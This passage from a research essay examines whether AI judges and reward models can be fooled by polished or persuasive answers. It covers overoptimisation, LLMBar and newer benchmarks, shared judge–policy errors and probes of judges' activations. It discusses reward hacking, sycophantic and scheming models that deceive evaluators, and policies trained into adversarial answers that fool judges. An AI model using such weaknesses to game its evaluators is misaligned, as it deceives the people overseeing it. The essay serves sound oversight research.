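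In the example, choosing from more answers makes the gain or loss larger but never turns one into the other. With 1,000 answers, the factor 1.766 becomes about 3.24 and nothing else changes. Real reward models behave worse than this.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As they selected from more answers, the true score rose at first and later fell. It followed the formula

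R = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the policy's usual ones, α is the initial benefit, and β is the rate at which the benefit erodes. The researchers fitted this form on selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

Their main explanation for the fall is that hard selection reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart. It contrasts this with the milder regressional kind, in which the measure is imperfect, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases, so good results under light selection don't guarantee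 good results under heavy selection.

Very large errors could also cause trouble. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution and tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for high scores then pushes the goal towards its minimum. This might happen with a judge that usually scores answers sensibly but gives enormous scores to a few bad ones, which an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss.

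Gao and colleagues also provide one of the few direct tests of the fourth premise, and their result goes against it. They optimised two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The larger policy gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. They had expected it to exploit the reward model faster, but the true score peaked at almost the same distance *d* for both policies, and the gap between predicted and true scores was also similar. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, so the fifth premise holds only if this improvement comes too slowly to help.

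The experiment compared only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues caution that neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model. They also note that their experiment leaves out errors in the standard itself, and cite the robot hand as an example. If the large reward model misjudged an answer, the experiment still treated its score as correct. The warning about weak judges is largely about errors of this kind, so the result is evidence against the fourth premise but does not refute it.

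### Overlooking, persuasion and deception

The weakest step in the argument is its use of the word "something" to cover both polish and persuasion. Most of the evidence for the first premise concerns polish, while the fourth premise is much more plausible for persuasive arguments. GPT-4 could already write a fluent, well-organised paragraph, and a model ten times as capable probably can't make one much more fluent. How good an argument for a wrong answer can be has no such obvious limit. If polish levels off while judges keep improving, the preference found in LLMBar should fade, but that would be little evidence about persuasion.

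The flood barrier article says that the town will pay with a property tax, and the request is for a one-sentence summary. A judge that prefers the five-paragraph essay has overlooked the instruction. Another bad reply might name the state as the payer in a single sentence and add a note arguing that state law makes property taxes state revenue. A judge that checks the claim, follows the argument and accepts it has been persuaded. The same reply is deception if the policy's own working shows that it had identified the town as the payer and chose the argument because the judge would believe it.

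Overlooking and persuasion happen in the judge, while deception is something the policy does. A policy can persuade a judge with a false argument that it "believes", and it can give a deceptive answer that persuades no one. The difference matters in the robot hand example. OpenAI's post describes agents that trick their evaluators, but the robot need not have represented the evaluators, because training could have produced the same movement by reinforcing whatever people approved of.

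Some of what we learn from judges that overlook an ignored instruction also applies to judges that are persuaded by a false argument. Selection favours whatever wins the judge's approval, regardless of why the judge is wrong, so the worked example applies equally to a long essay and a clever false proof. Overlooking an ignored instruction also shows that a judge can reach the wrong verdict with the right information in front of it, and a persuasive argument might exploit that.

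The remedies don't carry over nearly as well. Rules that put the instruction first helped GPT-4 by directing it to what it should check, but a judge that is already examining the right claim gains little from being told to examine it. Error rates don't carry over either. A judge that misses a fifth of ignored instructions might catch nearly all false proofs, or almost none. The capability gap is irrelevant to counting sentences, but it should matter a great deal when the judge has to find the flaw in an argument.

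The boundary between overlooking and persuasion is not always sharp. GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution to a maths problem that it could solve by itself. It had the ability to catch the error, as in overlooking, but the proposed solution misled it, as in persuasion.

The incentive to persuade extends to deception. If a judge rewards convincing falsehoods, training favours a policy that produces them knowingly as much as one that produces them by accident. A policy that can predict which errors the judge tends to miss may produce such falsehoods more reliably. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts this kind of reward hacking once models have situational awareness, roughly an understanding of their own circumstances, including how people train and evaluate them.

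However, showing that a policy deceives requires evidence about the policy itself, such as reasoning that contradicts its answer, not just evidence that its answers persuade judges. LLMBar comes closest to providing this with the replies that GPT-4 wrote to mislead, but GPT-4 was asked to write them that way.

Deception could also look quite different in tests. In the interview *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, Ajeya Cotra compares people overseeing advanced models to a child trying to judge adults. She distinguishes "saints", which want to do what people really want, from "sycophants", which want approval, and "schemers", which have aims of their own. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* explains that a sycophant might state falsehoods to convince people that things are going well, without any ulterior motive. A schemer may behave impeccably during training to serve its own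 aims.

One would expect judge hacking from a sycophant, but a schemer might avoid it whenever it thought someone would check. A low rate of judge hacking would therefore be reassuring about sycophants but only weak evidence about schemers. For the same reason, a judge's preference for polish is much better evidence about approval-seeking than about hidden aims.

### What each reading predicts

Better judges should score higher on old tests such as LLMBar whether the preference for polish is a passing flaw or an early form of the danger. If it is a passing flaw, polish should also rarely mislead them on new pairs that nobody used in developing them. If it is an early form of the danger, the mistakes should reappear when stronger policies write subtler answers. A more informative test would therefore use the newest policies' answers to hard requests, with a reliable way to establish which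 answers are right.

The readings also differ about wider capability gaps. On the pessimistic reading, a fixed judge should accept more of a policy's wrong answers as the policy becomes more capable, while on the optimistic reading, the judge's own ability should matter most. Comparing a strong policy and weak judge with an evenly matched pair can't show which reading is right, because both the judge and the gap change. Wang points out that a crossed comparison is needed, with different judges at similar gaps.

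It also matters whether researchers measure the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts or the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer. If a weak policy is wrong 40% of the time and the judge accepts a fifth of its wrong answers, about 12% of the accepted answers are wrong. If a stronger policy is wrong only 10% of the time but the judge accepts half of its wrong answers, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. The pessimistic reading is right that the judge in this example has become much easier to fool, but users are better off because its approval is more reliable. They would be worse off only if the judge deteriorated faster than the policy improved, or if the remaining errors were more harmful.

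Probing a judge's internal state could help show whether it overlooked an instruction or was persuaded by the answer. If judges merely overlook instructions, a probe should often find that they register the fault even when they choose the faulty answer. Developers might then correct the verdict with a better prompt or use the probe itself. If a judge was persuaded, or never understood the problem, the probe should find no such signal, or one that points to the wrong answer. A signal for an obvious fault, such as five paragraphs where the user asked for one sentence, would fit both explanations. For the optimistic explanation, that judges merely overlook instructions, to hold, the probe must also find the signal for faults near the limit of the judge's ability.

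The two views differ most clearly in what they predict when a model is trained on a judge's verdicts. If the flaw is minor, training should improve the answers, perhaps with some unnecessary length, and correcting for length should remove most of the problem. If the flaw is the start of something worse, the judge's approval should keep rising after correctness has stalled or begun to fall, and each correction should shift the errors to whatever the judge still misses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives some early support to the more pessimistic view. Policies trained with judges that reason before deciding were rated much higher by a separate, stronger judge than policies trained with ordinary judges. But they achieved this by writing adversarial answers that also scored highly on a widely used benchmark.

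## Do more capable judges stop being swayed?

Newer judges score higher on LLMBar, but this may only mean that its old pairs have become easy. There is good evidence that the pairs have become easier, and some evidence that judges' preference for polish has also shrunk. Even if it has, judges might not be keeping pace with the models they judge, and there is very little evidence that they are.

### Newer scores on LLMBar

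In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five judges on several existing benchmarks and found that LLMBar is approaching saturation, the point where good judges get nearly everything right. But their average on LLMBar covers every pair, including the 100 natural ones that were already easy for GPT-4 in 2023.

Smaller judges still do badly on the adversarial pairs. In *VERA*, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 56.1% and 55.0% after the researchers fine-tuned them as judges on the JudgeLM data. The larger model was better on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can pick the objectively correct answer (60.2% against 56.5%), but no better on the adversarial pairs. The two judges reached 65% and 70% only after further training that concentrated on their mistakes, still below GPT-4's score with a plain prompt in 2023. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram,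 2026) reports an average of 45.6% for 50 open models. Neither study included the strongest proprietary models.

Liu and colleagues provide the best comparison across generations. They gave every judge the same prompt with rules and averaged each judge's accuracy over both orders. GPT-4 scored 79.3%, close to the 81% calculated from the original study's results if every pair counts equally, so the two sets of figures are comparable. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

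| Judge | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 97.5 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.0 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 95.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 72.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.0 | 32.4 |

The three Llama models with 70 billion parameters are the most informative because they differ in training but not in size. From the oldest to the newest, accuracy rose by about 10 points on the natural pairs and by 47 on the adversarial ones, where the more polished answer follows the instruction less well. The larger gain on the adversarial pairs would be expected if the preference for polish had shrunk.

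But the scores could have another cause. Zeng and colleagues kept many of the adversarial pairs because they misled ChatGPT, so a newer judge with different weaknesses would do better on those pairs even if it had just as many weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that most adversarial pairs were of medium difficulty across their judges, and they suggest that different judges may be misled by different pairs. LLMBar has also been public since 2023, so later models may have seen some of it in training. Settling the question would require building new pairs against a current judge in the same way. Even on the old pairs, GPT-4o was wrong on 15.5% of the adversarial ones and only 2.5% of the natural ones.

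A judge can lose the preference through fine-tuning, without becoming more capable in general. Liu and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. It scored 79.9% on the adversarial pairs, about the same as GPT-4, while Llama 3 8B itself scored 43.6%. Fine-tuning can also make a judge worse. Prometheus 2, another specialised judge, scored 37.3%, about 22 points less than the model it was built on. If the right training can make an 8-billion-parameter model as resistant to polish as GPT-4, then failures on LLMBar are better evidence of how developers trained a judge than of what weak judges can't do.

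Reward models have improved too. The two small ones in the 2023 study did worse than chance, while Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-4 reward model scored 84.6% in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

### How much the prompt matters

Liu and colleagues also combined 25 open models with 15 ways of prompting them. On the adversarial pairs, average scores ranged from 36.3% to 81.3% across models and from 40.8% to 61.8% across prompts, so the choice of model made about twice as much difference as the choice of prompt. The effect of the model was also more predictable, since the models ranked almost the same under the simplest prompt as they did over all 15.

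The worst prompt, which had the judge assess several aspects of quality in turn before deciding, lowered average accuracy by about 13 points compared with the simple prompt. This may be because a judge that has to comment on qualities such as fluency then gives credit for them. The best prompt, which had the judge analyse each answer alone before comparing the two, raised accuracy by about 8 points.

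Better prompts help strong judges less. With the most suitable prompt for each model, Llama 3.1 8B gained 18.5 points and Llama 3.1 405B gained 4.7. Even so, the small model reached only 69.4%, below the 83.1% that the large model scored with the simple prompt. The weakest models gained little, presumably because they could not use the extra guidance.

The prompt can still affect the accuracy of much newer judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy was 99.6% with a basic prompt but 82.3% with a long one. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at about 97% with every prompt.

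### Can newer judges check longer lists of requirements?

The instructions in LLMBar are short, and many contain a single request. Real instructions often combine several requirements on length, format, content and tone, and an answer can meet most of them but fail one. Three tests from 2026 measure whether judges notice such a failure.

Wen and colleagues collected 842 instructions for IF-RewardBench, averaging about five requirements each. Some came from longer conversations and others from system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight answers, and annotators or scripts checked each answer against each requirement. The researchers counted one answer as better than another only if it did at least as well on every requirement and better on at least one.

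They used a Kendall correlation to measure how well a judge's ranking matched these preferences. The correlation is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are wrong as right. With a checklist of the requirements, Gemini 3 Pro did best, at 0.609. GPT-5.1 reached 0.525, and the best open model, GLM-4.6, reached 0.422. A separate group of human annotators reached 0.755. If we ignore ties, Gemini 3 Pro put about 80% of the pairs in the right order and the humans about 88%.

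The judges were weakest at spotting violations. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.909 for requirements an answer had met and 0.681 for those it had violated. Part of this gap arises because violations were rarer, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. The human annotators also did worse on violations, scoring 0.744, compared with 0.923 for requirements that were met.

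Without the checklist, the judges had to compare whole answers, and nearly all of them did worse. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.572 to 0.513 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.395 to 0.288. This supports giving judges a rubric, though the best rubric-guided judge was still clearly behind the annotators. No specialised reward model scored above 0.2, so Nemotron-4's high LLMBar score may not be a good guide to how reward models handle longer instructions.

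Wen and colleagues also found that answers from stronger models were harder to judge, which they attribute to the answers being better and more alike. Two answers that meet almost every requirement are hard to rank even for a careful judge, and choosing the wrong one does little harm. This result is the closest their study comes to testing whether judges keep up with the models they judge, but it doesn't show that stronger models' violations are harder to see.

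*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on one answer at a time. Its 141 instructions contain 653 requirements, and human annotators marked each requirement as met, partly met or violated. In one example, the user asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter e, and the answer is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." Both sentences are grammatical, but "near", "lone" and "tree" contain an e.

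The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled 85.8% of the requirements correctly. GPT-5.2 reached 80.9% at best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 82.8%. The answers met 555 of the 653 requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as met would have scored 85.0%, higher than either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

For this reason, the researchers also averaged the F1 scores for the three labels, giving each label equal weight. On this measure, the undiscriminating judge would get about 0.31, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.637. Judges did well on met requirements, worse on violations and much worse on partly met requirements. They marked partly met requirements as met more often than as partly met. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as partly met, although the human annotators agreed closely on a sample.

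The answers in MCJudgeBench came from Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers chose because stronger ones make too few mistakes to be informative. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are far more capable than Qwen3-4B, so even a large capability advantage doesn't ensure that a judge notices ignored requirements. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 may do better than the judges in both tests.

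### Why did another test find violations easy to detect?

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SEQUOR*. They tested whether AI judges could be trusted to score models in long conversations where users impose rules such as avoiding pronouns. Two proprietary models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, each wrote one answer that followed a given rule and another that broke it. Four open judges correctly identified 98.1% to 98.8% of the answers that broke the rule, but only 84.9% to 91.1% of those that followed it.

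Most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers obtained the answers. A model told to break a rule is likely to break it openly, whereas a model trying to comply may slip in a single place, like the e in "tree". Some of the answers meant to follow the rule may also have broken it by accident. The researchers inspected only a subset, so a judge that rejected such an answer could have been right.

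The rules also favoured the judges. Canaverde and colleagues discarded rules on which three AI judges often disagreed, then tested those same three judges and a fourth. This left rules that judges found clear, whereas LLMBar's filter kept pairs that judges got wrong. The result is good evidence that current judges can catch open violations of clear rules, even in answers by models that are probably stronger than they are. It doesn't show whether they would catch subtler violations.

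None of the three tests shows whether polish misleads the newest judges less. In SEQUOR and MCJudgeBench, the judge assesses each requirement separately, with no second, more attractive answer to compare. IF-RewardBench does compare answers, but its annotators removed pairs where the answers differed a lot in style or the worse answer was better written. That made the labels more reliable, but it also removed the cases LLMBar was built to study. The low scores on IF-RewardBench show that judges miss violations even when the answers differ little in polish.

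### What is still hard to judge

In IF-RewardBench, judges were better at checking numbers and formats than at checking style or whether an answer suited a social situation. The gap between judges and people was also largest for style and situation. Wen and colleagues think yes or no may be the wrong way to judge such requirements, since a reply can be more or less polite. Judges also had more trouble when an instruction chained several requirements or made one conditional on another.

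Judges did worse when an instruction had more requirements or came after several turns of conversation. They sometimes failed to recognise that a system prompt takes priority over the user's request. Strong judges made more errors on requests governed by a system prompt than on simple ones, but did about equally well on both when given a checklist. This suggests that working out which requirements apply is a separate source of failure from checking them.

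The hardest requirements to judge are often ones that a program can't check either, so a judge's better performance on numbers and formats is of limited use.

### Do judges that reason first do better?

Judges trained to reason before they answer generally do better, whereas GPT-4 did worse on LLMBar in 2023 when a prompt asked it to reason. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the best judge on LLMBar's adversarial pairs was o1-mini, a reasoning model, even though six other models matched or beat it on the natural pairs. Asking the 25 open models to explain themselves first made almost no difference on average (53.6% against 53.5%). When Wen and colleagues switched off thinking mode, the correlation on checklists fell from 0.422 to 0.284 for GLM-4.6 and from 0.285 to 0.253 for Qwen3-32B. On MCJudgeBench, Lee and colleagues found that reasoning improved the average F1 of all four judges they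 tested with and without it, but made some of them less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its label in repeated runs for 14.1% of requirements with reasoning and 2.9% without. Reasoning seems to help judges find violations, but it can also lead them to different conclusions about borderline cases from one run to the next.

### Small judges, answer keys and shared mistakes

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) examines whether small models can judge as well as large ones. It tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on answers to questions in maths, science and general reasoning. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time, and Qwen3-4B was less than two percentage points behind. One of the two models that wrote the answers had 32 billion parameters, more than twice as many as any judge.

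The researchers gave every judge the correct answer, so even the weak judges had only to decide whether two answers matched, and the capability gap hardly mattered. The study also didn't include a large proprietary judge for comparison, so the question in its title remains open. It does show that small judges are good enough for work where an answer key exists.

Its results on combining judges are more relevant to oversight. If one judge isn't reliable enough, a developer might ask three and follow the majority. If each judge were right about 89% of the time and they made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. The best panel in the study (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus) was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points better than Phi-4 alone. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the top judges share most of their mistakes.

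Some of this overlap is to be expected, because two of the three judges on the best panel are versions of the same model. The program that decided which answers were correct may also have made errors, and every judge that disagreed with it would then have appeared to make the same mistake. But these two factors are unlikely to explain nearly all of the missing improvement. Letting three judges criticise each other's verdicts didn't help either, as every such group did worse than its best member alone.

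Shared mistakes are more dangerous when they occur between a judge and the policy. A policy that believes a false claim will repeat it, and a judge that believes the same claim will approve the answer even if it is neither persuasive nor polished. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) focuses on these shared mistakes. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one may reduce the total number of errors but increase the proportion of the remaining errors that the judge and policy have in common, particularly if both learned from similar data. The protection a stronger judge gives therefore depends on which mistakes it still makes, as well as how many.

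### How far can human labels correct a weak judge?

A developer who knows that a judge is biased can use some human labels to measure the bias and correct for it. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner and colleagues show that there is a limit to how far this can go when the judge is no better than the model it judges.

Suppose a developer wants to measure how often a policy answers yes-or-no questions correctly. The judge answers the same questions, and the developer counts the policy as right whenever the two agree. The judge can label a practically unlimited number of questions this way, while people label only a small sample. Combining the two sets of labels optimally reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and whether the policy is actually right.

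If the policy and the judge are both right on 90% of questions, each is wrong on 100 questions out of 1,000. The best case is that they never make the same mistake. They then disagree on 200 questions, and the policy is wrong on half of those. This gives

ρ² = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.44

so the judge saves the developer 44% of the human labels. If *p* is the accuracy that the judge and the policy share, the best case is

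ρ² = 1 − 1/(2p)

which is always below one half. A judge that is only as accurate as the policy can therefore never save more than half of the labels, however many verdicts it gives. A judge that was right on 99% of the questions could save up to 90%.

Shared mistakes make the saving smaller. If the judge and the policy make mistakes independently, they will both be wrong on about 10 of the 1,000 questions, and the saving falls to 39%. If they share half of their mistakes, it falls to 20%. If they share all of them, the judge agrees with the policy every time, so its verdicts can't reveal any of the policy's mistakes.

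The limit applies to the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, so a weaker model can avoid it on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. But judges must become more accurate as policies improve. A judge whose verdicts are 98% accurate falls short when the policy is right 99% of the time, even though it would have been very useful for judging an earlier policy. The same problem appeared in MCJudgeBench, where several strong judges were less accurate than a rule that approved everything.

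Correcting the overall estimate also helps less with training than with measurement. A developer can use human labels to measure how much a judge over-approves long answers, which is enough to adjust a ranking. But training needs a reward for each answer, and an accurate average doesn't show which approved answers were wrong. To find those, the developer needs either a judge that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones or a way to get more information from the existing judge.

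## Does a swayed judge lack the right information or fail to use it?

A judge that prefers the five-paragraph essay on the flood barrier may still represent internally that the essay ignores the request. In that case, a better prompt or a probe could recover the information. If the judge has no such representation, the developer needs a more capable judge or an outside check, and someone overseeing the most capable model available may have neither.

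Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for unused information of this kind in 50 open-weight judges, models whose activations anyone can inspect. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes trained on the same judges' activations matched them 84.6%.

The 45.6% is an average of each judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers. With only one order, the figure was 48.3%, because position bias partly hid the preference for longer answers. Of the 50 judges, 36 scored below chance, although the median judge scored 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs.

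### How the probes work

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram showed each judge a request with two answers and recorded the activations at the point where the judge was about to name the winner. They did this for both orders and averaged the results. They then compressed the activations to 48 numbers, x₁ to x₄₈, and fitted the formula

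P(first answer is better) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)

where σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the probabilities agree as well as possible with the human labels on four fifths of the pairs. The probe then judges the remaining fifth, and the procedure repeats until every pair has been in the test group once. The judge itself doesn't change.

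A probe this small can't do much reasoning, so whatever it uses must already be in the activations in a fairly simple form. A second kind of probe, which uses even less information, scored 75.8%. Its only input is the verdict each layer would give if the judge stopped there.

### Did the probes just learn to pick the shorter answer?

Always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs. Nobody told the judges this, but the probes could learn it from their training data, which were human labels on pairs of the same kind. A probe could therefore score about 80% by reading length from the judge's activations and picking the shorter answer. Most of the probes' 84.6% score might then show only that judges register length.

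To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, headers, lists and bold text, and removed their influence from the activations. New probes trained on the remaining activations scored 68.6%. With randomly shuffled labels, the same procedure gave 50.7%, so the method doesn't produce high scores by itself. In a separate test on pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4%, while the judge's verdicts scored 48.2%.

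About 68% is therefore a better estimate than 85% of what a developer could recover beyond length, but it is still rough. It may be too low, since an answer can be long because it adds things the user didn't ask for, and removing the effect of length then also removes information about compliance. It may also be too high, because the nine features don't include an engaging tone, and a probe can score well on pairs built to mislead by learning to pick the duller answer.

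A probe can't learn to pick the duller answer from ordinary pairs, because in those pairs the duller answer isn't usually right. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained probes only on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and tested them on the misleading ones. Accuracy fell for both the probes and the prompted judge, Llama 3.1 70B, but fell less for the probes on all but one misleading subset. Other models gave similar results. This is stronger evidence of unused information than the 84.6%, although it doesn't show how much there is.

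Mukherjee and Sitaram's own probes generalised poorly. When they trained probes on some benchmarks and applied them directly to another, the probes beat the verdicts on only one benchmark out of eight. If the probes had detected a general signal of which answer is better, they should have done well on all eight. At least part of what they learned was probably specific to each benchmark.

The same doubt applies to an experiment that used probes to label training data. The researchers trained a small policy on LLMBar pairs labeled by a judge's verdicts, by a probe or by people, and tested it on 80 other pairs. The policy scored 46.3% when trained on the verdicts, 78.7% on the probe's labels and 82.5% on the human labels. But a policy that had learned only to prefer short answers might have done about as well as the one trained on the probe's labels.

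### Information that is present may still go unused

A probe that decodes the right answer from a judge's activations doesn't show that this information influenced the verdict. For example, the activations might encode that the essay has five paragraphs without this affecting the judge's choice.

To study influence, Mukherjee and Sitaram changed the activations of 41 judges. In one experiment, they ran a judge on a pair of answers, ran it again with the answers swapped, copied one layer's activations from the swapped run into the original run, and checked whether the verdict changed. The earliest layer where copying changed most verdicts was about 58% of the way through the model, but the final verdict became readable only about 91% of the way through. These depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten layers per judge on 8 to 12 pairs.

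They also located some of the biases. Switching off a few components that carried position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for components chosen at random. They also found a direction in the activations that represented length. Removing that direction eliminated the preference for longer answers, but it did not make the verdicts agree with the human labels more often.

This last result counts against a simple version of the optimistic explanation, in which the judge has already worked out the right verdict but its preference for length outweighs it. If that were so, removing the preference should have improved the verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim to have shown that the information is decodable and that parts of the judge influence the verdict, but they don't claim to have shown that the judge used what the probes found.

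Information can also get lost late in the judging process. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced which internal connections affected the answers of five models. They found a shared set of components that evaluates the text, followed by separate branches for ratings and for yes-or-no answers, and they attribute the inconsistency to the branches. The study concerns answer formats rather than polish, but it shows how a judge's output can misrepresent its evaluation.

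### Judging the answers separately first

If a judge fails to use the information it has, a different procedure might help without any access to its activations. In 64 of the 100 wrong LLMBar verdicts that *The Comparative Trap* examined, the judge correctly described the worse answer's flaws before giving its verdict. The prompt had asked for the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, so the judge may have listed a flaw without treating it as serious, but it had still found the flaw.

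The paper proposes a method called PRePair. The judge first assesses each answer without seeing the other, then reads both assessments and chooses. In one example, the user asks for the derivative of 2x² + 5x. One answer gives 2x + 5 in a friendly sentence, and the other is just "4x + 5". The judge works out that the friendly answer is wrong when assessing it alone, and has that assessment to read when it compares the two.

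On the adversarial pairs, PRePair raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 48.6% to 70.8% and that of GPT-4o-mini from 68.0% to 78.1%. Hiding the other answer during each assessment seems to have helped, since extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gains. GPT-4o-mini scored 63.0% when it explained itself before an ordinary comparison and 68.7% when it wrote separate assessments with both answers in view.

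Stronger judges gained much less. GPT-4 went from 77.7% to 80.9%, and GPT-4o only from 85.9% to 86.2%. On MT-Bench, which consists of normal chatbot answers, PRePair lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by about three points and left GPT-4o's unchanged.

The probe studies also suggest that probing helps weaker judges most. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's study, the weakest quarter of judges gave the right verdict 50% of the time, and probes raised this to 65%. The gap between the weakest and strongest quarters shrank from 17 points to 8. But probes on stronger judges were still more accurate, so stronger judges seem to hold more information as well as express it better. The study doesn't break these results down by model size, and its main panel included no model as large as 70 billion parameters. Maiya and colleagues did compare sizes, on text quality and common sense, and found that a probe on a small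 model almost always beat a prompted judge from the same family, even a much larger one.

Their probes in that comparison needed no human labels, which matters for tasks where nobody knows the right answer. The researchers had the model read two versions of a statement, one that the first answer was better and one that the second was. They looked for the direction in which the activations differed most across many such pairs, assuming it would reflect what the model believes.

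### Do judges admit what swayed them?

The easiest way to find out what swayed a judge would be to ask it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works by attaching invented labels to pairs of answers. For example, the labels might date one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured the change in how often the judge chose the first answer. They tested six judges on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing.

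Swapping the dates on the creative pairs changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first answer by 71 percentage points, but its stated reasons never mentioned the dates. On the factual pairs, the swap changed GPT-4o's rate by 30 points, and its stated reasons never mentioned the dates either.

A label's appearance in the judge's reasons also didn't show that it had affected the choice. On the factual pairs, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons, but swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only 3 points. The dates appeared in 57% of its reasons, and swapping them changed its choices by 32 points.

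These labels describe who wrote an answer and when, so the results may not carry over to polish. Judges might be more willing to mention polish because it sounds like a legitimate merit. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and defended the choice by praising their form. Marioriyad and colleagues also asked for the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not affect the choice. In *The Comparative Trap*, the explanations came first and often contained the right information. An explanation written before the verdict can therefore help a developer find a flaw, but one written afterwards is weak evidence of why the judge made its choice.

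### Why do probes barely help on JudgeBench?

JudgeBench tests whether judges can tell which of two answers to a hard problem is correct. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the judges' verdicts were right 54.5% of the time and the probes 54.8%. The table compares these accuracies, in percent, with those on their other benchmarks. The second column gives the accuracy of a rule that uses only length, and the verdict accuracies are averaged over both answer orders.

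| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdicts | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 51 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harm) | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

Judges may have the information they need to notice an ignored instruction but fail to use it, and they may lack the information to recognise errors on hard problems. If so, probes and better procedures could fix the first failure, but the second would require a more capable judge. That would be bad for oversight, because a stronger model's most worrying mistakes are likely to be of the second kind.

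But JudgeBench's problems are harder than LLMBar's, and length barely predicts which answer is right. Mukherjee and Sitaram emphasise the second difference. Across the eight benchmarks, probes helped most where length best predicted the human label, with a rank correlation of 0.90. They think probes help when a surface feature distorts the verdict, and that JudgeBench has no such feature. Chatbot Arena, a collection of ordinary human preferences, fits this explanation, since length predicts the label poorly there and probes add only 1.5 points.

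The correlation may only show that the probes use length, since such probes would also do best where length predicts the label. This could matter a lot on RewardBench 2, where the probes beat shuffled labels by only 8.6 points after the researchers removed the surface features.

On JudgeBench, the verdicts and the probes are both right about 55% of the time. The absence of a misleading surface feature also can't explain verdicts this poor, because if the judge had the right information and nothing distorted its verdicts, they should be well above chance. The most natural explanation is that the judge lacks the information.

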